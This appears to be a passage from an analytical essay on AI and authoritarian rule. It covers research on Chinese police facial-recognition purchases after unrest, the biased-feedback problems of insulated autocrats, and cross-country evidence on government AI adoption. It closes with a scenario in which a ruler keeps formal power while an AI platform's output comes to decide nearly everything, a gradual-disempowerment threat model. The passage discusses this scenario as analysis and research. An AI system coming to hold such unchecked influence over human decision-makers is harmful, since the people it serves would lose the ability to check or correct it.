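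China has about 1.4 billion people, so having someone watch one minute of footage of each person every day would take more than 4 million full-time staff. A government that wants to monitor everyone has to automate at least the initial screening.

None of these pressures requires Xi to let software choose the Politburo. The objection is fairly convincing for decisions a ruler makes himself, but much weaker for the millions that others make in his name.

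### Unrest and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurements of why local authorities buy AI and what it does for them. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of purchases from facial-recognition companies by the police and other security agencies, found by searching nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

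Their basic model covers prefectures, the level of government between province and county:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls.

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as size, and the quarter effect removes nationwide changes. The estimated β was about 0.20, with both quantities measured in standard deviations. Using the study's summary figures, that means roughly 18 more incidents in a quarter were followed by 0.7 more contracts in the next.

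Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can change the chance of a local protest, but there is little reason for it to change what the police buy except through the protest. Using only the unrest predicted from the weather, they found a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38.

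Measuring whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make the technology seem to cause protests. The researchers instead tested whether weather that usually brings unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. In the baseline version, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about a half. Purchases of AI by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run, modern cities having fewer protests.

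The companies gained too. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (49%) than it otherwise would have, some of them for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to begin exporting.

Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, because a force with fewer officers on patrol has fewer people who could refuse an order in the street. The hiring change is not evidence that software decided whom to arrest. Officers can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, but they still choose what to do about it.

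The figures describe local purchases in the 2010s, before governments had useful language models, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Ryan and colleagues found in 2025 that the Party was using market mechanisms to encourage private innovation in censorship, so companies still seem to benefit from political control. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more sceptical about AI's effect on protest. They point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that surveillance didn't stop demonstrations against Covid restrictions from spreading to several cities in November 2022. This is compatible with the earlier figures, because a technology that weakens one cause of local unrest by a quarter could easily fail against a grievance shared across the country. Neither of the later works estimates how much police AI has reduced protest since 2020.

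### The autocrat's information problem

Rulers who punish people for bad news tend to hear less of it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which this problem reinforces itself. Repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls from power. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes bad policies more likely.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make an insulated ruler's errors worse, even though it can show him what people are doing without an election or a free press. His ideology influences what the software looks for and how officials interpret the results, so the data can reflect his own prejudices. Democracies have biased software too, but the people it harms have a better chance of exposing it.

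Suppose two districts have equally many government critics. Last year the police arrested 60 in the first and 40 in the second, only because more officers worked in the first. Software trained on those arrests sends 60% of the patrols to the first district. If arrests rise and fall with patrols, the police will again arrest 60 people in the first district and 40 in the second, and the forecast will look perfect. A newspaper or an opposition politician might ask why the first district has more arrests, but without them the error could last for years.

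A common reply is that sensors let a ruler bypass officials who lie, as Zero Trust's satellite checks on village roads were meant to do. This is a good answer for physical facts.

Monitoring works less well when the target itself is wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe how, in Xi's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city flats to improve the statistics, and some of these people later became poor again. A satellite could have confirmed that they had moved, which officials would have counted as success, but someone had to find out how they were living to see the failure.

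Sensors are also poor at measuring loyalty, because people who know that the state is watching may pretend to be content. A camera can count a cheering crowd but not the people in it who would cheer if they were free to stay at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials can still distort the results, by suppressing alerts when their superiors want calm or exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems may overstate how reliable those systems are.

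Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma", which resembles the choice that censors face. A low threshold for alerts angers innocent people, while a high one misses real opponents. Having people check every alert reduces the errors but loses much of the speed that made AI attractive, so a ruler in a hurry has a reason to accept the software's label without review.

They think better AI can't remove this dilemma, and they are probably right that some trade-off will remain. How much that trade-off hurts the ruler depends on whom the system flags. Public anger helped to end the health codes, but Xinjiang's Muslims had little chance to object.

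### Do autocracies adopt AI faster?

If insulation made rulers slower to delegate, autocracies should on average hand over fewer decisions than democracies with similar wealth and technology. There is too little evidence to tell whether they do.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) make the most direct comparison of China and the United States in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*. They looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in ten series of public documents from sources connected to the two governments. They found almost none in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten series showed statistically significant signs. The method measures what officials do instead of what they announce, but ten series are too few to rank two governments. The method also can't show whether an official who used AI to write a notice made the decision in it.

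Surveys haven't filled the gap. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) reports on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including Saudi Arabia and Singapore but not China. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* examines 200 government uses and warns that its findings don't generalise to other uses.

More research covers surveillance. According to *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance*, a news report on a Carnegie Endowment study, liberal democracies were more likely than other governments to use AI surveillance. They are also richer, which may explain part of the difference. Unver and Ertan, in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that China and the United States both export AI to democracies and autocracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI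 systems under different kinds of government. The features that can help authoritarian rule, such as weak oversight and relying too much on automation, didn't correspond closely to the type of government.

Public opinion might still slow AI adoption in democracies. In surveys from 47 countries, Kiss and Rosa-García (*Democracy and AI Acceptance*) found that people in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI and trusted it less. If elected leaders follow their voters, unelected leaders could find it easier to adopt AI, the opposite of what the insulation objection predicts. But the surveys measured attitudes and don't show what governments did.

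This evidence suggests that whether a country is democratic isn't enough to predict how much AI its government uses. It provides very little information about how much governments delegate to AI. To learn about that, researchers would need to compare similar systems, such as sentencing software in a Chinese court and an American one, and count how often judges reject the advice in each.

### Every formal power, and nobody to check

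Even if insulation reduces the pressure on a ruler to delegate, he could still lose control. Suppose he appoints every minister and general, can ban any model and signs every important order. Each morning he reads an AI platform's assessment of which provinces are restless and which brigades are ready for war. When he doubts an answer, he checks it against a second system from another ministry, which gives the same answer because it uses the same data. He has dismissed the veteran general who might have told him that the figures looked wrong. He still has full formal authority, but the platform's output determines nearly all his decisions.

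In Aghion and Tirole's model, the insulated ruler is the uninformed superior who accepts whatever his subordinate proposes. But the model assumes that such a superior knows how closely the subordinate's interests match his own. The insulated ruler doesn't, because he has no independent way to find out whether the platform serves his interests, those of the ministry that runs it, or no one's in particular.

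In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors remarked that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. A critic replied that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well. The reply is reasonable, but shareholders can read audited accounts and sell their shares if they don't like what they see. A ruler who has silenced the press and frightened his officials has removed most of the equivalent checks.

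Davidson would answer that a truthful AI adviser could warn the ruler. This may work if someone builds one and he can recognise that it is truthful. But the people who build it work for him too, and they may fear giving him bad news as much as his generals do. If two systems gave conflicting assessments of whether the army was ready, he would need someone who understood both and dared to tell him which was wrong.

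This kind of dependence needn't leave all humans powerless. Much of the real authority could pass to the few people who maintain the platform and choose its data, and they might use it deliberately. But if they understood the system little better than the ruler did, it's possible that no one would hold that authority.

No public evidence shows that Xi depends on software in this way, and it isn't among the six risks in Chen Yixin's article. Such dependence would be hard to see from outside, because the ruler would still chair the meetings, sign the orders and dismiss anyone he chose.
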